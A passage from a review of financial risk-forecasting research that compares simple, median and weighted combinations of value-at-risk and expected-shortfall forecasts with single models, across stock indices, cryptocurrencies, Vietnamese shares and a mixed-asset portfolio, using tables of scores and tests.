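| HAR-Range | 9.8 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| CARE | 9.5 | 14.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| CAViaR | 9.0 | 12.8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Simple average of all five methods | 10.0 | 13.9 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Simple average without historical simulation | 10.3 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Relative score, without historical simulation | 10.3 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
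| Minimum score, without historical simulation | 10.5 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

Over the full test period, every combination beat every single method at both probability levels. The same was true under the quantile score and three other joint scores, although the smallest margin was only 0.1 points.

Averaging over indices favours methods that perform consistently. HAR-Range beat the simple average on three of the five indices at the 1% level, but its poor result on the Nikkei kept it from leading overall. On the S&P 500, HAR-Range scored 10.8 and no combination scored more than 10.6, so a bank that trades only US shares would have seen a different ranking. That ranking also depends on the score, because minimum score combining beat HAR-Range by 26.8 to 26.4 when VaR was scored alone.

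The split into halves shows why choosing the past leader is risky. CARE had the best average score of the four single methods in the first half but came third in the second. Someone who adopted it in mid-2013 because of its record would have had a skill score of 5.2 over the next four years, compared with 6.5 for the simple average. HAR-Range scored 6.4 over those years, but it had come second in the first half. The simple average without historical simulation beat the best single method by 0.2 points in the first half and 0.1 in the second.

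Estimated weights helped a little at the 1% level and not at all at the 5% level. Taylor's explanation is that the four good methods were almost equally accurate at 5%, with skill scores from 4.2 to 4.4, so equal weights were already close to ideal. At 1% the scores ranged from 8.7 to 9.8, which left more to gain from weighting. But the 1% weights were also estimated from far fewer exceedances, and they beat the simple average by only 0.2 points.

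These margins are also small in absolute terms. The AL score of the FTSE 100 forecasts was around −4 at the 5% level, so the simple average's lead of 0.3 points over the best single method is a difference of roughly 0.01 in the score. Overstating the volatility of normally distributed losses by about 8% would worsen the score by the same amount.

The six combinations were also well calibrated, each failing one of 30 tests (three tests on five indices at two levels). CAViaR failed none, CARE one, GJR-GARCH five, HAR-Range six and historical simulation 17. The combinations therefore weren't better calibrated than CAViaR, but they avoided most of HAR-Range's calibration failures without losing its accuracy.

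### What a poor member costs

Adding historical simulation lowered the simple average's skill score at the 1% level from 10.3 to 10.0. Most of the drop came from the Nikkei, where the score fell from 14.1 to 13.0. A poor method does less harm to an average when its errors offset those of the other methods. On the CAC 40 the average scored better with historical simulation included, at 8.7 against 8.3, and in the second half of the test period the two versions scored almost the same.

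Adding historical simulation to the pool also hurt the weighted combinations, although they should be able to ignore a bad method. At the 1% level, minimum score combining lost 0.3 points and relative score combining lost only 0.1. Minimum score combining has to estimate two more weights when historical simulation is included, and Taylor found that historical simulation received some weight even though it was the least accurate method.

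The share of poor methods in the pool matters more than their number. Taylor and Wang chose their smaller pools by judgement, looking for diverse methods that were likely to be accurate, and kept some simple benchmarks in each. The pool of six consists of historical simulation over 250 days, EWMA, a GARCH model, a GJR-GARCH model with realised variance, a CAViaR model and a CARE model with realised variance.

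| Pool size | Simple methods | Their share of a simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 10% |
| 27 | 3 | 11% |
| 14 | 2 | 14% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |

A simple average of the six methods therefore gives a third of the weight to the two that are probably the weakest. The results below are hard to treat as a test of pool size alone, because the small pools also differ from the large one in quality and variety.

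### From ninety methods to six

The next table gives skill scores averaged over the six indices and five scoring functions, with 250-day historical simulation as the benchmark. These scores can't be compared with Taylor's.

| Rule | 90 methods | 27 | 14 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic selection | 13.5 | 13.7 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| Simple average | 14.1 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| Median | 14.2 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
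| Trimmed mean, both ends | 14.0 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Trimmed mean, mildest dropped | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| Probability averaging | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Relative score | 14.4 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Minimum score | 14.5 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

With 90 methods to choose from, dynamic selection did worse than all 19 combining rules. With so many candidates, the method with the best recent scores was probably often just lucky. Selection also failed six of 24 calibration tests, three of them for ES, while the simple average failed three and the median two.

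Selection improved as the pool shrank, and with six methods its skill score was 14.5, against 13.6 for the simple average. Taylor and Wang also ranked dynamic selection and the 19 rules from best to worst for every index and score. With six methods, the simple average had a mean rank of 11.0 and selection 12.1, so the simple average tended to place higher even though its mean score was lower. Selection probably scored much better on a few indices and slightly worse on others.

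The same choice doesn't arise with weighted rules, because they can give the better methods more weight without relying on one. Minimum score combining had the best or joint best score at every pool size, and its highest score, 14.9, came from the pools of 14 and six. Most of the 76 methods dropped in going from 90 to 14 were variants of methods that remained in the smaller pools, so dropping them removed many weights to estimate and little information.

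Taylor and Wang also took a simple average of the forecasts from the other 18 combining rules. With 90 methods it scored 14.5, level with minimum score combining, without requiring a choice of the best rule. With six methods it scored 14.4, losing some ground when a few of its components were weak. Another rule shifts weight between the simple average and relative score combining as volatility changes. On the FTSE 100 it gave the simple average less weight in volatile periods, which suggests that past records are more useful then. But its overall score with 90 methods was 14.3, no better than that of relative score combining alone.

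More flexible combinations sometimes scored worse. One trimming rule can drop any number of forecasts from either end, separately for VaR and ES, so it includes all the other trimmed means as special cases. With 90 methods, it scored 13.8, below the plain average. The deepest-pair rules scored 14.0, below the ordinary median.

### Shorter estimation windows

Taylor and Wang repeated the exercise using 900-day windows instead of 1,800-day ones, both to fit the individual methods and to estimate the combining rules. The test days and the benchmark stayed the same, so these scores are comparable with those in the previous table.

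| Rule | 90 methods | 27 | 14 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic selection | 14.9 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| Simple average | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Median | 15.1 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| Trimmed mean, mildest dropped | 15.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Probability averaging | 16.0 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Relative score | 15.7 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Minimum score | 15.7 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 17.3 |

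The simple average has no weights to estimate, so its gain must come from better individual forecasts. With six methods, it gained 1.6 points, while dynamic selection gained 2.6 and relative score combining 2.7. The extra point probably comes from using a more recent record of which methods are doing well, but Taylor and Wang shortened both windows at once, so the two effects can't be fully separated.

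The evidence for selection is much stronger in this version. With six methods, selection beat the simple average by 17.1 to 15.2, and its mean rank was 6.5 against 11.3. It was also ahead with 14 or 27 methods, and the two were level in the full pool of 90. A 900-day window should contain only 22 or 23 exceedances, which is little evidence for choosing a method, so selection can succeed only if some methods are better for long periods. These are most likely the methods that use realised variance.

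Relative score combining still beat selection in every pool, but by only 0.3 points with six methods and 0.1 with 14. A bank that had a few good methods and tracked their performance well would have lost little accuracy by using one at a time.

Shortening the window from 1,800 to 900 days also changed the order of two weighted rules. Minimum score combining scored 14.6 against 14.3 for relative score combining with 1,800 days, but fell behind with 900 days, at 16.2 against 16.7. Minimum score combining has 52 free weights in a pool of 27, while relative score combining has one parameter.

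Taylor and Wang tried only these two window lengths, on a single test period, so the results don't show that 900 days is the best choice in general. For much of the 2010s, a 900-day window would have contained no severe crisis.

### Pools that understate risk

With 90 methods and the longer windows, most of the rules that beat the simple average without using past weights produce more severe forecasts. The simple average scored 14.1. Dropping the mildest forecasts raised the score to 14.3, and probability averaging raised it to 14.4, while dropping the most severe forecasts lowered it to 13.8. Taylor and Wang conclude that the pool as a whole tended to understate risk.

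No average can remove this kind of shared error. Calibration tests support the same conclusion. With the pool of 90, probability averaging passed all 24 tests, as did only two other rules, both forms of minimum score combining.

The correction did not help consistently, however. With 900-day windows, dropping the mildest forecasts gained almost nothing in the pool of 90 methods and lost 0.3 points in the pool of 14. Probability averaging was one point better than the simple average with 90 methods but worse with 14. A rule that makes every forecast more severe helps when the pool is too mild and hurts otherwise, and a risk manager would need past data to know whether it is.

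### Removing weak methods before combining

Amendola and colleagues used a pool of much more uneven quality. Their 32 models include historical simulation over windows as short as 25 days and nine versions of realised GARCH, which links the variance to a volatility measure from intraday prices. Several of these performed badly. On the Shanghai Composite at the 2.5% level, the models' average FZ0 ranged from −3.486 for the best to −1.402 for the worst. That gap is about ten times the 0.211 between historical simulation and Student-t GARCH on the stock-bond portfolio described earlier.

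They counted the indices on which each method passed six calibration tests at the 5% significance level, three for VaR and three for ES, and was also in the 75% model confidence set for FZ0. The table gives these counts, out of nine indices, and the average FZ0 for the two indices reported in detail. A lower FZ0 is better.

| Method | Both conditions met, 2.5% | Both conditions met, 1% | FZ0, S&P 500, 2.5% | FZ0, Shanghai, 2.5% |
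|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAViaR with realised bipower variation | 5 | 4 | −3.635 | −3.473 |
| GJR-GARCH, normal shocks adjusted for skewness and fat tails | 5 | 3 | −3.426 | −3.348 |
| Simple average of all 32 | 3 | 3 | −3.524 | −3.429 |
| Median of all 32 | 3 | 3 | −3.509 | −3.382 |
| Relative score, all 32 | 5 | 5 | −3.614 | −3.472 |
| Minimum score, all 32 | 3 | 4 | −3.517 | −3.429 |
| Simple average of the surviving models | 5 | 3 | −3.578 | −3.458 |
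| Relative score, models that survive on recent scores | 7 | 6 | −3.609 | −3.480 |
| Minimum score, models that survive on recent scores | 6 | 5 | −3.597 | −3.481 |

Bipower variation is a form of realised variance that is less sensitive to price jumps. The methods in the last three rows first remove the weaker models with the model confidence set procedure, and the last two evaluate the models with a score that gives more weight to recent days.

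The simple average beat most of the models in the pool, although it looks poor in this table. On the S&P 500, its FZ0 was −3.524, against a mean of −3.274 for the 32 models. Only three models did better, all of them CAViaR models that use a realised volatility measure. On the Shanghai Composite, six models did better. Equal weighting therefore still protected against choosing a bad model, even though several in the pool performed very badly.

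It lost heavily to the best model, though. The gap of 0.111 on the S&P 500 is about what a forecaster would lose by understating the volatility of normal losses by 18%. No combination beat the CAViaR model with bipower variation on that index. Taylor's HAR-Range, which also uses intraday information, beat every combination on the S&P 500 too. In both cases the leading method had better data, and averaging it with many methods based on closing prices diluted its advantage.

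Removing weak models closed about half of the gap on the S&P 500, improving the simple average from −3.524 to −3.578. Weighting all 32 models by relative score, with no test to remove models first, did better, at −3.614. On these two indices, removing models first barely improved relative score combining. It made more difference to minimum score combining, which, with the full pool, has to estimate 62 free weights from about 25 expected exceedances. On the Shanghai Composite, minimum score combining with all 32 models had the same FZ0 as the simple average to three decimals, so the estimated weights may have been close to equal.

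Amendola and colleagues base their main argument on the number of indices on which each method met both conditions. Combining the models with the best recent record, using relative score weights, met both on seven indices at the 2.5% level and six at the 1% level. No other method in the study did as well at either level, and the simple average and the median met both on three.

Seven of the nine indices is about as many as a perfect forecaster could expect. Even correct forecasts would fail at least one of the six tests about 26% of the time if the tests were independent, and 5% of the time if they always agreed. A perfect forecaster would therefore pass all six on an average of between 6.6 and 8.6 indices, and might still drop out of the confidence set by chance on some of them.

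The lead over the best single models, seven indices against five, is modest because it rests on only two indices, and stock indices move together. The three CAViaR models with realised volatility measures scored four, five and five at the 2.5% level and five, four and five at the 1% level. A bank that had chosen any of them because it trusted intraday data would have done better than the simple average of the pool, and about as well as most of the more elaborate combinations.

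The winning rule also depends on the weight of 0.06 that Amendola and colleagues gave to each new day's score. For the Shanghai Composite, the rule dropped out of the confidence set when the weight was 0.03, while at 0.09 it stayed in and the minimum score version dropped out. Membership of the set on any one index is therefore sensitive to this weight.

### The mean, the median and the trimmed mean

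With 14 or more methods, the mean, the median and the symmetric trimmed mean were within 0.2 points of each other for both window lengths that Taylor and Wang tried. With six methods, the median beat the mean by 0.3 points for the longer windows and 0.6 for the shorter ones. This is consistent with the make-up of that pool, since two of the six methods are simple and the median leaves out their forecasts if they lie at the extremes.

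In the pool of 32 the order was reversed, and the mean beat the median by 0.015 on the S&P 500 and 0.047 on the Shanghai Composite. The accurate models in that pool were a minority that used intraday prices, and the median does badly in pools like that. Neither result is strong enough to recommend one rule for every pool. The crisis studies don't settle the choice either, because the simple average and the median also finished close together there.

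Wang and Cheng (2022), in *Forecasting value at risk and expected shortfall using high‐frequency data*, found no gain from combining models by the mean, the median or a trimmed mean. They forecast the risk of the Chinese stock market with generalised autoregressive score (GAS) models, which adjust the forecast each day in the direction that would have improved its score on the latest return. The models add realised volatility from different sources in domestic and foreign markets.

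Combining the models in that pool is unlikely to improve the forecasts. The models share the same equations and the same Chinese returns, so their errors are probably highly correlated. They also differ in quality, because domestic volatility was more informative than foreign volatility, and Asian and US markets were more informative than European ones. Similarly, when Wang and Cheng averaged the volatility measures before forecasting, the average was less informative than the measures from some individual markets.

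Studies that estimate weights report better results, including on Chinese data. Lu, Sheng and Zhang (2022), in *Forecasting VaR and ES using the joint regression combined forecasting model*, used a joint regression to choose weights for VaR and ES forecasts at the 5%, 2.5% and 1% levels. Overall, their combination had a lower joint score than the individual models and their average. Storti and Wang (2021), in *Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk*, combined VaR forecasts at several probability levels, using weights that minimise the quantile score, and computed ES as a weighted average of the combined quantiles. On six stock indices, their results favoured this approach over each individual model and a simple average.

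In both of these papers, the best-performing rule is the one the paper proposes, and the same is true of Taylor's first study and that of Amendola and colleagues. Wang and Cheng, who found no gain, were proposing a forecasting model rather than a way to combine forecasts. Authors have more reason to tune a rule they are introducing than the simple average they compare it with. That is a reason to expect somewhat smaller gains in practice, though it doesn't make the reported ones false.

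### Which differences are larger than chance

*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that the difference between two forecasts' scores is known in advance except on days when the loss goes beyond at least one of them. The effective sample size is therefore the number of exceedances. Taylor's 2,000 test days at the 1% level contain about as much information as 400 days at the 5% level, and the 1% results of Amendola and colleagues rest on eight or nine expected exceedances per index. Small gains are especially hard to confirm. If the distance between two forecasts stays the same, halving the gap between their scores roughly quadruples the number of exceedances needed to detect it.

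Of Taylor's 100 model confidence sets, CARE was in 96, HAR-Range in 95, CAViaR in 90 and GJR-GARCH in 79. Five of the six combinations were in all 100 and the other was in 99. The combinations were thus almost never clearly worse than the best method, which is an advantage over GJR-GARCH. They also scored better than CARE and HAR-Range in every average, but on individual indices the difference was rarely large enough for the procedure to exclude those two.

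The evidence against dynamic selection is somewhat stronger in the large pool. For the 90 methods, Taylor and Wang computed 30 confidence sets at the 75% level, one for each index and score. Selection was in 18 of them, the simple average and the median were each in 27, and the average of all the combining rules was in 28. Still, the procedure failed to reject selection in more than half the cases. They report no confidence sets for the smaller pools, so no formal test supports the simple average's deficit of 1.9 points against selection with six methods and short windows. That deficit is three times as large as the simple average's lead over selection with 90 methods and long windows, so it is unlikely to be pure noise.

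The clearest rejections of equal weights come from the uneven pool of 32. At the 2.5% level, the simple average was in the confidence set on six of nine indices and the median on five, while three combinations that weighted preselected models by past scores were in the set on all nine. The differences were smaller at the 1% level, where the simple average was in six sets and the median and the best combinations were each in seven.

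The tests can be biased when exceedances are few. If no loss exceeds either forecast, the milder forecast has the better score every day, and the difference may be significant in the Diebold-Mariano test even when the milder forecast is worse. Coelho compared six models on seven stock indices in 250-day windows at the 2.5% level. Of the significant results favouring the milder model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more severe one.

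The model confidence set relies on similar comparisons, so it could also favour mild forecasts. In Taylor and Wang's pool of 90, probability averaging and a trimmed mean that drops the mildest forecasts had better average scores than the simple average, but each was in 24 confidence sets, compared with 27 for the simple average. The bias may have contributed, but their forecasts could also have been too severe on one or two indices. Coelho found that a bootstrap version of the Diebold-Mariano test largely avoids the bias. The model confidence set usually takes its critical values from a bootstrap too, and with 45 expected exceedances per index the bias is probably small. It is a greater concern for the 1% results of Amendola and colleagues, where a method that understates risk could remain in the set because there were too few large losses to reveal the error.

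## Cryptocurrencies, emerging markets and mixed portfolios

Combining forecasts has a weaker record outside the main stock indices. On cryptocurrencies and Vietnamese shares, an individual model often beat the combinations, though sometimes only narrowly. On a portfolio of shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, combinations with estimated weights beat every individual model by a wide margin, but the better forecasts hardly improved the investment results. Most other assets have only one or two studies, or none.

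### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Trucíos and Taylor (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall of Cryptocurrencies*, compared ten single models and ten combining rules on daily Bitcoin and Ethereum returns from August 2017 to July 2022. They fitted the models to rolling windows of 1,000 days and tested the forecasts on the last 800 days, from 14 May 2020. Over 800 days, 20 exceedances are expected at the 2.5% level and 40 at the 5% level. They left out the 1% level because the test period was too short.

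Cryptocurrencies are a hard test because their prices move so much. Over the whole sample, annualised volatility was 81% for Bitcoin and 102% for Ethereum. On 12 March 2020, the day after the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic, Bitcoin lost about 40% of its value and Ethereum about 45%. That day is before the test period but in every estimation window, so it affected all the forecasts.

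Earlier studies had recommended different models for cryptocurrencies, and Trucíos and Taylor put most of them in the pool:

- The GAS model updates the variance using an assumed fat-tailed distribution, so one extreme return raises the forecast less than it would in a GARCH model.
- Markov-switching GARCH moves between two regimes, each with its own variance equation.
- The robust bootstrap treats any return larger than about three standard deviations as an ordinary one when it updates the variance.
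- FIGARCH lets the effect of a shock fade very slowly, and NAGARCH lets losses raise volatility more than gains do.
- Three versions of CAViaR share a VaR equation but differ in how they extend it into the tail or estimate ES.

The benchmarks were plain GARCH and GJR-GARCH. The combining rules were the simple average, the median, the mildest forecast, the most severe forecast, minimum score combining and relative score combining. The last two were each tested in three versions, which use different joint scores to set the weights.

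The table gives average AL scores, where lower is better. The "typical single model" row is the mean of the ten models' scores.

| Method | Bitcoin, 2.5% | Bitcoin, 5% | Ethereum, 2.5% | Ethereum, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 3.413 | 3.217 | 3.650 | 3.447 |
| GAS | 3.407 | 3.227 | 3.627 | 3.448 |
| Markov-switching GARCH | 3.432 | 3.226 | 3.693 | 3.475 |
| Typical single model | 3.429 | 3.229 | 3.684 | 3.468 |
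| Simple average | 3.418 | 3.222 | 3.667 | 3.460 |
| Median | 3.411 | 3.219 | 3.659 | 3.454 |
| Minimum score (AL version) | 3.448 | 3.239 | 3.657 | 3.469 |
| Relative score (AL version) | 3.467 | 3.242 | 3.712 | 3.476 |

The simple average beat the typical single model in all four columns, and the median did slightly better than the average. But a single model, either GARCH or GAS, had the best score in each column. For Bitcoin, the median was only 0.002 to 0.004 behind the best model, and it ranked first at the 2.5% level under two other joint scores. For Ethereum at the 2.5% level, it was 0.032 behind, about the gap that would result from overstating the volatility of normally distributed losses by 13%.

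The median probably did worse on Ethereum because half the models forecast poorly there, which made the middle forecasts less reliable. Markov-switching GARCH, the robust bootstrap and the three CAViaR versions all scored well behind the other five models.

Trucíos and Taylor conclude that combining could not outperform the better individual models. But those models could be identified only in hindsight. A risk manager who followed the studies that favoured regime switching, the robust bootstrap or CAViaR would have done worse than the simple average for both coins at both levels. Following the studies that favoured GAS would have beaten the average in three of the four cases. GARCH, the simplest benchmark, beat it in all four.

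### Why the weighted rules did badly on cryptocurrencies

The six weighted rules scored better than the simple average in only one of 24 comparisons across the two coins and two levels. Trucíos and Taylor suspect that outliers distorted both the weights and some of the models.

The crash of March 2020 shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose one method had forecast a Bitcoin VaR of 10% and an ES of 14% for 12 March, and another had forecast 11% and 15.4%. The loss that day, measured as a log return, was 50.3%. At the 2.5% level, the second method would score about 13 points better on that day, which would improve its average over a 1,000-day window by 0.013. That is more than the gap between GAS and the simple average on Bitcoin. A rule that sets weights by past scores would therefore favour whichever method happened to make the more severe forecast for that one day.

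Trucíos and Taylor also estimated the weights on the same 1,000 days they used to fit the models. A flexible model can look better on those days than on new data. This may be why relative score combining did poorly on Ethereum at the 2.5% level, where its three versions scored between 3.710 and 3.720. The CAViaR versions, which choose their parameters to fit past quantiles closely, scored between 3.698 and 3.795, so the combining rule may have given them too much weight. Taylor and Wang avoided this problem by estimating weights from past out-of-sample forecasts.

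Their other explanation is that all ten models use only the coin's own past prices, so the models' errors probably overlap a good deal.

### Differences over time and between the coins

Trucíos and Taylor treated any method that failed any of six calibration tests as unsuitable, regardless of its score, which ruled out some accurate combinations. On Bitcoin at the 2.5% level, the median had the second-best AL score of all 20 methods but failed one VaR test. Relative score combining with the AL score passed every test at both levels, although its score at the 2.5% level was the second worst. On Ethereum, the simple average and the median passed every test at both levels.

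The model confidence set kept almost every method for both coins, which is unsurprising with so few exceedances. Trucíos and Taylor therefore also used Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, which compares two methods over a moving window of days and can detect when one does better for only part of the period. The test adjusts for the many windows examined.

For Ethereum, GAS significantly outperformed every other well-calibrated method in the test for at least part of the period, including the simple average at the 2.5% level. No method ever significantly outperformed GAS. For Bitcoin, the only clear result was that GAS briefly outperformed one version of minimum score combining on two of the four scores. The Ethereum result is stronger evidence for a single model, but with many pairs to compare, a lead in one stretch under one score is an easy standard to meet.

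Li (2022), in *A Joint Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Combination Framework*, an honours thesis written in 2018, adds Bitcoin Cash, Ethereum Classic and Litecoin. The thesis uses intraday data and the 1% and 5% levels. Li reports that the results favoured combining VaR and ES jointly. The thesis predates the crash of 2020, so it doesn't show how the combination weights behave after an extreme day.

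### Vietnam

Trung Le's *Forecasting value-at-risk and expected shortfall in emerging market* (2024) tests whether combining helps in the Vietnamese stock market. It compares one-day forecasts from seven single models and ten combinations at several probability levels, using data that include the Covid-19 pandemic. The combinations forecast reasonably well, but one of the single models often beat them. Combinations with optimised weights did no better than simple ones.

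Le also used the fluctuation test, which suggested that the combinations' relative performance worsened mainly in unstable periods. Bayer found the opposite for US shares, where penalised combinations helped most during the crisis. These results may be compatible, since Bayer's lasso could drop a failing model, while an average still includes the models that react most slowly when volatility jumps.

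Results from one market aren't enough to conclude that combining fails in emerging markets generally. Amendola and colleagues studied nine indices, including those of China, India, Mexico and Brazil, and found that combinations of preselected models did well. On Chinese shares, the regression weights of Lu and colleagues beat both the single models and their average. The evidence conflicts, and the pools of models differ too much to say whether the markets or the methods explain the conflict.

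### A portfolio of shares, bonds, commodities and currencies

The strongest result for estimated weights comes from a mixed portfolio. Happersberger, Lohre and Nolte (2019), in *Estimating Portfolio Risk for Tail Risk Protection Strategies*, forecast the 1% VaR and ES of a portfolio with 35% in shares, 40% in government bonds and 15% in commodities, plus currency positions. They tested the forecasts on 5,348 days from October 1996 to March 2017, where about 53 exceedances would be expected.

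Daily closing returns understate the correlation between markets in a worldwide portfolio because the markets close at different times. Tokyo closes before New York opens, for example, so a fall in US prices affects Japanese prices only on the next day. A model that uses these returns therefore overstates the benefit of diversification. Happersberger and colleagues adjusted the returns of markets that close early, using a regression on the previous day's returns in markets that close later. This raised the portfolio's estimated risk by about 15% on average. They still evaluated the forecasts against the original returns.

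Their pool had nine methods:

- historical simulation
- the Cornish-Fisher method, which adjusts a normal quantile for skewness and fat tails
- RiskMetrics, an EWMA model of all the assets' variances and correlations
- CARE
- GARCH with an extreme-value tail
- copula-GARCH, which fits a GARCH model to each asset and joins them with a copula, a function that lets assets fall together in extreme conditions
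- three GAS models

They compared the simple average with a weighted combination that minimises the average FZ0 over the past 500 days. It uses separate weights for VaR and ES, and the weights in each set are non-negative and sum to one. Unlike Taylor's minimum score combining, it weights the ES forecasts themselves instead of the spacings between VaR and ES, so it doesn't guarantee an ES above the VaR.

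| Method | Average FZ0 | Exceedances | Lead of the weighted combination (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted combination | 0.281 | 56 | |
| Copula-GARCH | 0.348 | 71 | 3.20 |
| GARCH with extreme-value tail | 0.363 | 44 | 5.09 |
| RiskMetrics | 0.388 | 72 | 3.74 |
| Simple average | 0.390 | 49 | 6.48 |
| Historical simulation | 0.601 | 57 | 2.91 |

The weighted combination beat the best single method by 0.067 and the simple average by 0.108, and both differences were significant in Diebold-Mariano tests. It was also the only method to pass every calibration test at the 10% level. The simple average beat six of the nine methods, even though its score was worsened by historical simulation and the Cornish-Fisher method (0.582), which were far behind the rest. The other three methods did not beat it significantly. Happersberger and colleagues report similar results for four other portfolios,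 including one of bonds.

This is surprising, because a 500-day window should contain only five exceedances at the 1% level and nine methods need 16 free weights, so estimation error should have been severe. The large differences in quality within the pool may have helped, but they explain the lead over the simple average better than the lead over copula-GARCH. Neither Taylor nor Trucíos and Taylor found gains close to this size with similar rules, and Happersberger and colleagues were testing their own rule, so other researchers should repeat the result before banks rely on it.

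The weights changed a good deal over time. Copula-GARCH received 51% of the ES weight on average, and RiskMetrics was also important despite its middling score. Happersberger and colleagues suggest that RiskMetrics stabilised the combination because it has no parameters to estimate. The VaR and ES weights overlapped by 64% on average, but in some periods they did not overlap at all.

### Better scores and investment results

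Happersberger and colleagues then used each method's forecasts to run two strategies that protect a portfolio against large losses. Both move money between the portfolio and a money-market investment, without borrowing.

Risk targeting holds the ES at a chosen level, here 1.5% of the investor's money. The share invested in the portfolio is the target divided by the ES forecast, up to 100%. If the forecast is 3%, the investor invests half the money in the portfolio. If it is 1%, the formula gives 150%, so the investor invests 100%.

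Portfolio insurance protects a minimum value, or floor, in this case 95% of the total value at the start of each year. The investor puts a multiple of the cushion, which is the current value minus the floor, into the risky portfolio. With a value of 100, a floor of 95 and a multiple of eight, the investor would hold 40 in the risky portfolio. If the value fell to 97, the holding would drop to 16. In the dynamic version that Happersberger and colleagues tested, the multiple moves in the opposite direction to the ES forecast.

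The next table shows results after trading costs for October 1996 to March 2017. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the money-market rate divided by volatility, and the maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

| Forecasts used | Risk targeting: Sharpe ratio | Risk targeting: maximum drawdown (%) | Portfolio insurance: Sharpe ratio | Portfolio insurance: maximum drawdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
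| Weighted combination | 0.57 | 21.39 | 0.63 | 14.60 |
| Simple average | 0.55 | 22.00 | 0.62 | 14.25 |
| Copula-GARCH | 0.58 | 21.63 | 0.63 | 14.68 |
| Historical simulation | 0.53 | 25.82 | 0.63 | 13.91 |

Without protection, the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 and a maximum drawdown of 31.80%. Both strategies reduced the maximum drawdown, but the choice of forecast mattered much less than one would expect from the scores. Under risk targeting, the weighted combination did slightly better than the simple average and about as well as copula-GARCH. Under portfolio insurance, historical simulation did as well as any other method, despite having the worst joint score.

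The strategies' rules explain most of this. Under risk targeting, the forecast has no effect when it is below the target, and with the weighted combination the investor held 95% in the portfolio on average. Portfolio insurance reduces the holding as the cushion shrinks, even if the forecast is poor. Happersberger and colleagues call this a second line of defence.

They also repeated risk targeting on the other four portfolios and calculated the ratio of annual return to maximum drawdown. On the main portfolio, the ratio was 0.28 for the weighted combination and 0.26 for the simple average. The two tied on the bond portfolio and on a mix of 30% shares and 70% bonds, and the simple average was ahead by 0.01 on the other two. They report no significance tests for any of the investment results. A more accurate forecast is probably worth more to a bank, whose capital depends directly on its ES,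 than to an investor who follows one of these strategies.

### Oil, futures and currencies

The one older study on energy covers only VaR. Chiu, Chuang and Lai (2010), in *The performance of composite forecast models of value-at-risk in the energy market*, forecast the risk of Brent and WTI crude oil with five methods and with linear combinations of two or more of them. The Hull and White method, a close relative of filtered historical simulation, performed best. Chiu and colleagues found that careful combinations gave "reasonable results", which is a weaker claim than that they outperformed the single methods.

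Pesaran, Schleicher and Zaffaroni (2009), in *Model averaging in risk management with an application to futures markets*, studied averages of volatility models for portfolios of several assets. They were mainly concerned that a portfolio manager might unknowingly rely on a false model. They developed a VaR test that applies in the same way to a single model and to an average of models. Like other calibration tests, it doesn't rank methods by accuracy.

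For currencies and commodities other than oil, the main evidence under a joint score comes from the mixed portfolio of Happersberger and colleagues, which can't show how combining would work on an exchange rate or a metal alone. For bonds, the evidence comes from a separate portfolio in the same study and from the bond funds in He and Rachev's portfolios, where equal weights did about as well as learned weights.

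### Horizons beyond one day

Banks and investors often need forecasts for ten days or more, but almost all studies of forecast combinations use a one-day horizon. Le leaves longer horizons to further research. Le's earlier paper, *Forecasting Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall with Mixed Data Sampling* (2020), used daily returns to forecast VaR and ES directly over longer periods for a wide range of assets. These forecasts significantly outperformed GARCH-based ones, but the paper compared only single models. The nearest evidence on combining forecasts over longer periods is the monthly study by Wu and colleagues, which averaged regressions on economic variables.

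Combining forecasts may help more at longer horizons, because the models' forecasts differ more. Suppose EWMA and GARCH both put today's volatility at 2%, and GARCH has a long-run volatility of 1%, with the variance forecast to close 5% of its gap to the long-run level each day. EWMA's volatility forecast is then 8% higher than GARCH's over the next ten days and 17% higher over the next 20. If volatility falls back more slowly than GARCH predicts, the true volatility lies between the two forecasts.

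But the gain would be much harder to demonstrate. A test period of 2,000 trading days contains only 200 separate ten-day periods, which should include five exceedances at the 2.5% level. Overlapping periods give more observations but little new information, since a one-day crash appears in ten of them.

### Results by asset class

The table compares combinations with the single model that scored best over the whole test period. Differences are in the average FZ0 or AL score unless marked otherwise, and both scores give the same differences. Where a study tried several weighted rules, the weighted column shows the best one, which makes weighting look better than it should. A dash means no separate result.

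| Asset and probability level | Study | Simple average | Median | Best weighted rule | Statistically distinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stock indices, 1% | Taylor | Better by 0.5 skill points | – | Better by 0.7 skill points | Rarely |
| S&P 500, 2.5% | Amendola and colleagues | Worse by 0.111 | Worse by 0.126 | Worse by 0.021 | Simple average rejected on 3 of the study's 9 indices |
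| Shanghai Composite, 2.5% | Amendola and colleagues | Worse by 0.057 | Worse by 0.104 | Worse by 0.005 | As for the S&P 500 |
| Vietnamese shares, several levels | Le | Often worse | – | Often worse | Mainly in unstable periods |
| Bitcoin, 2.5% | Trucíos and Taylor | Worse by 0.011 | Worse by 0.004 | Worse by 0.030 | No, apart from one short period |
| Bitcoin, 5% | Trucíos and Taylor | Worse by 0.005 | Worse by 0.002 | Worse by 0.022 | No |
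| Ethereum, 2.5% | Trucíos and Taylor | Worse by 0.040 | Worse by 0.032 | Worse by 0.030 | Only in part of the period |
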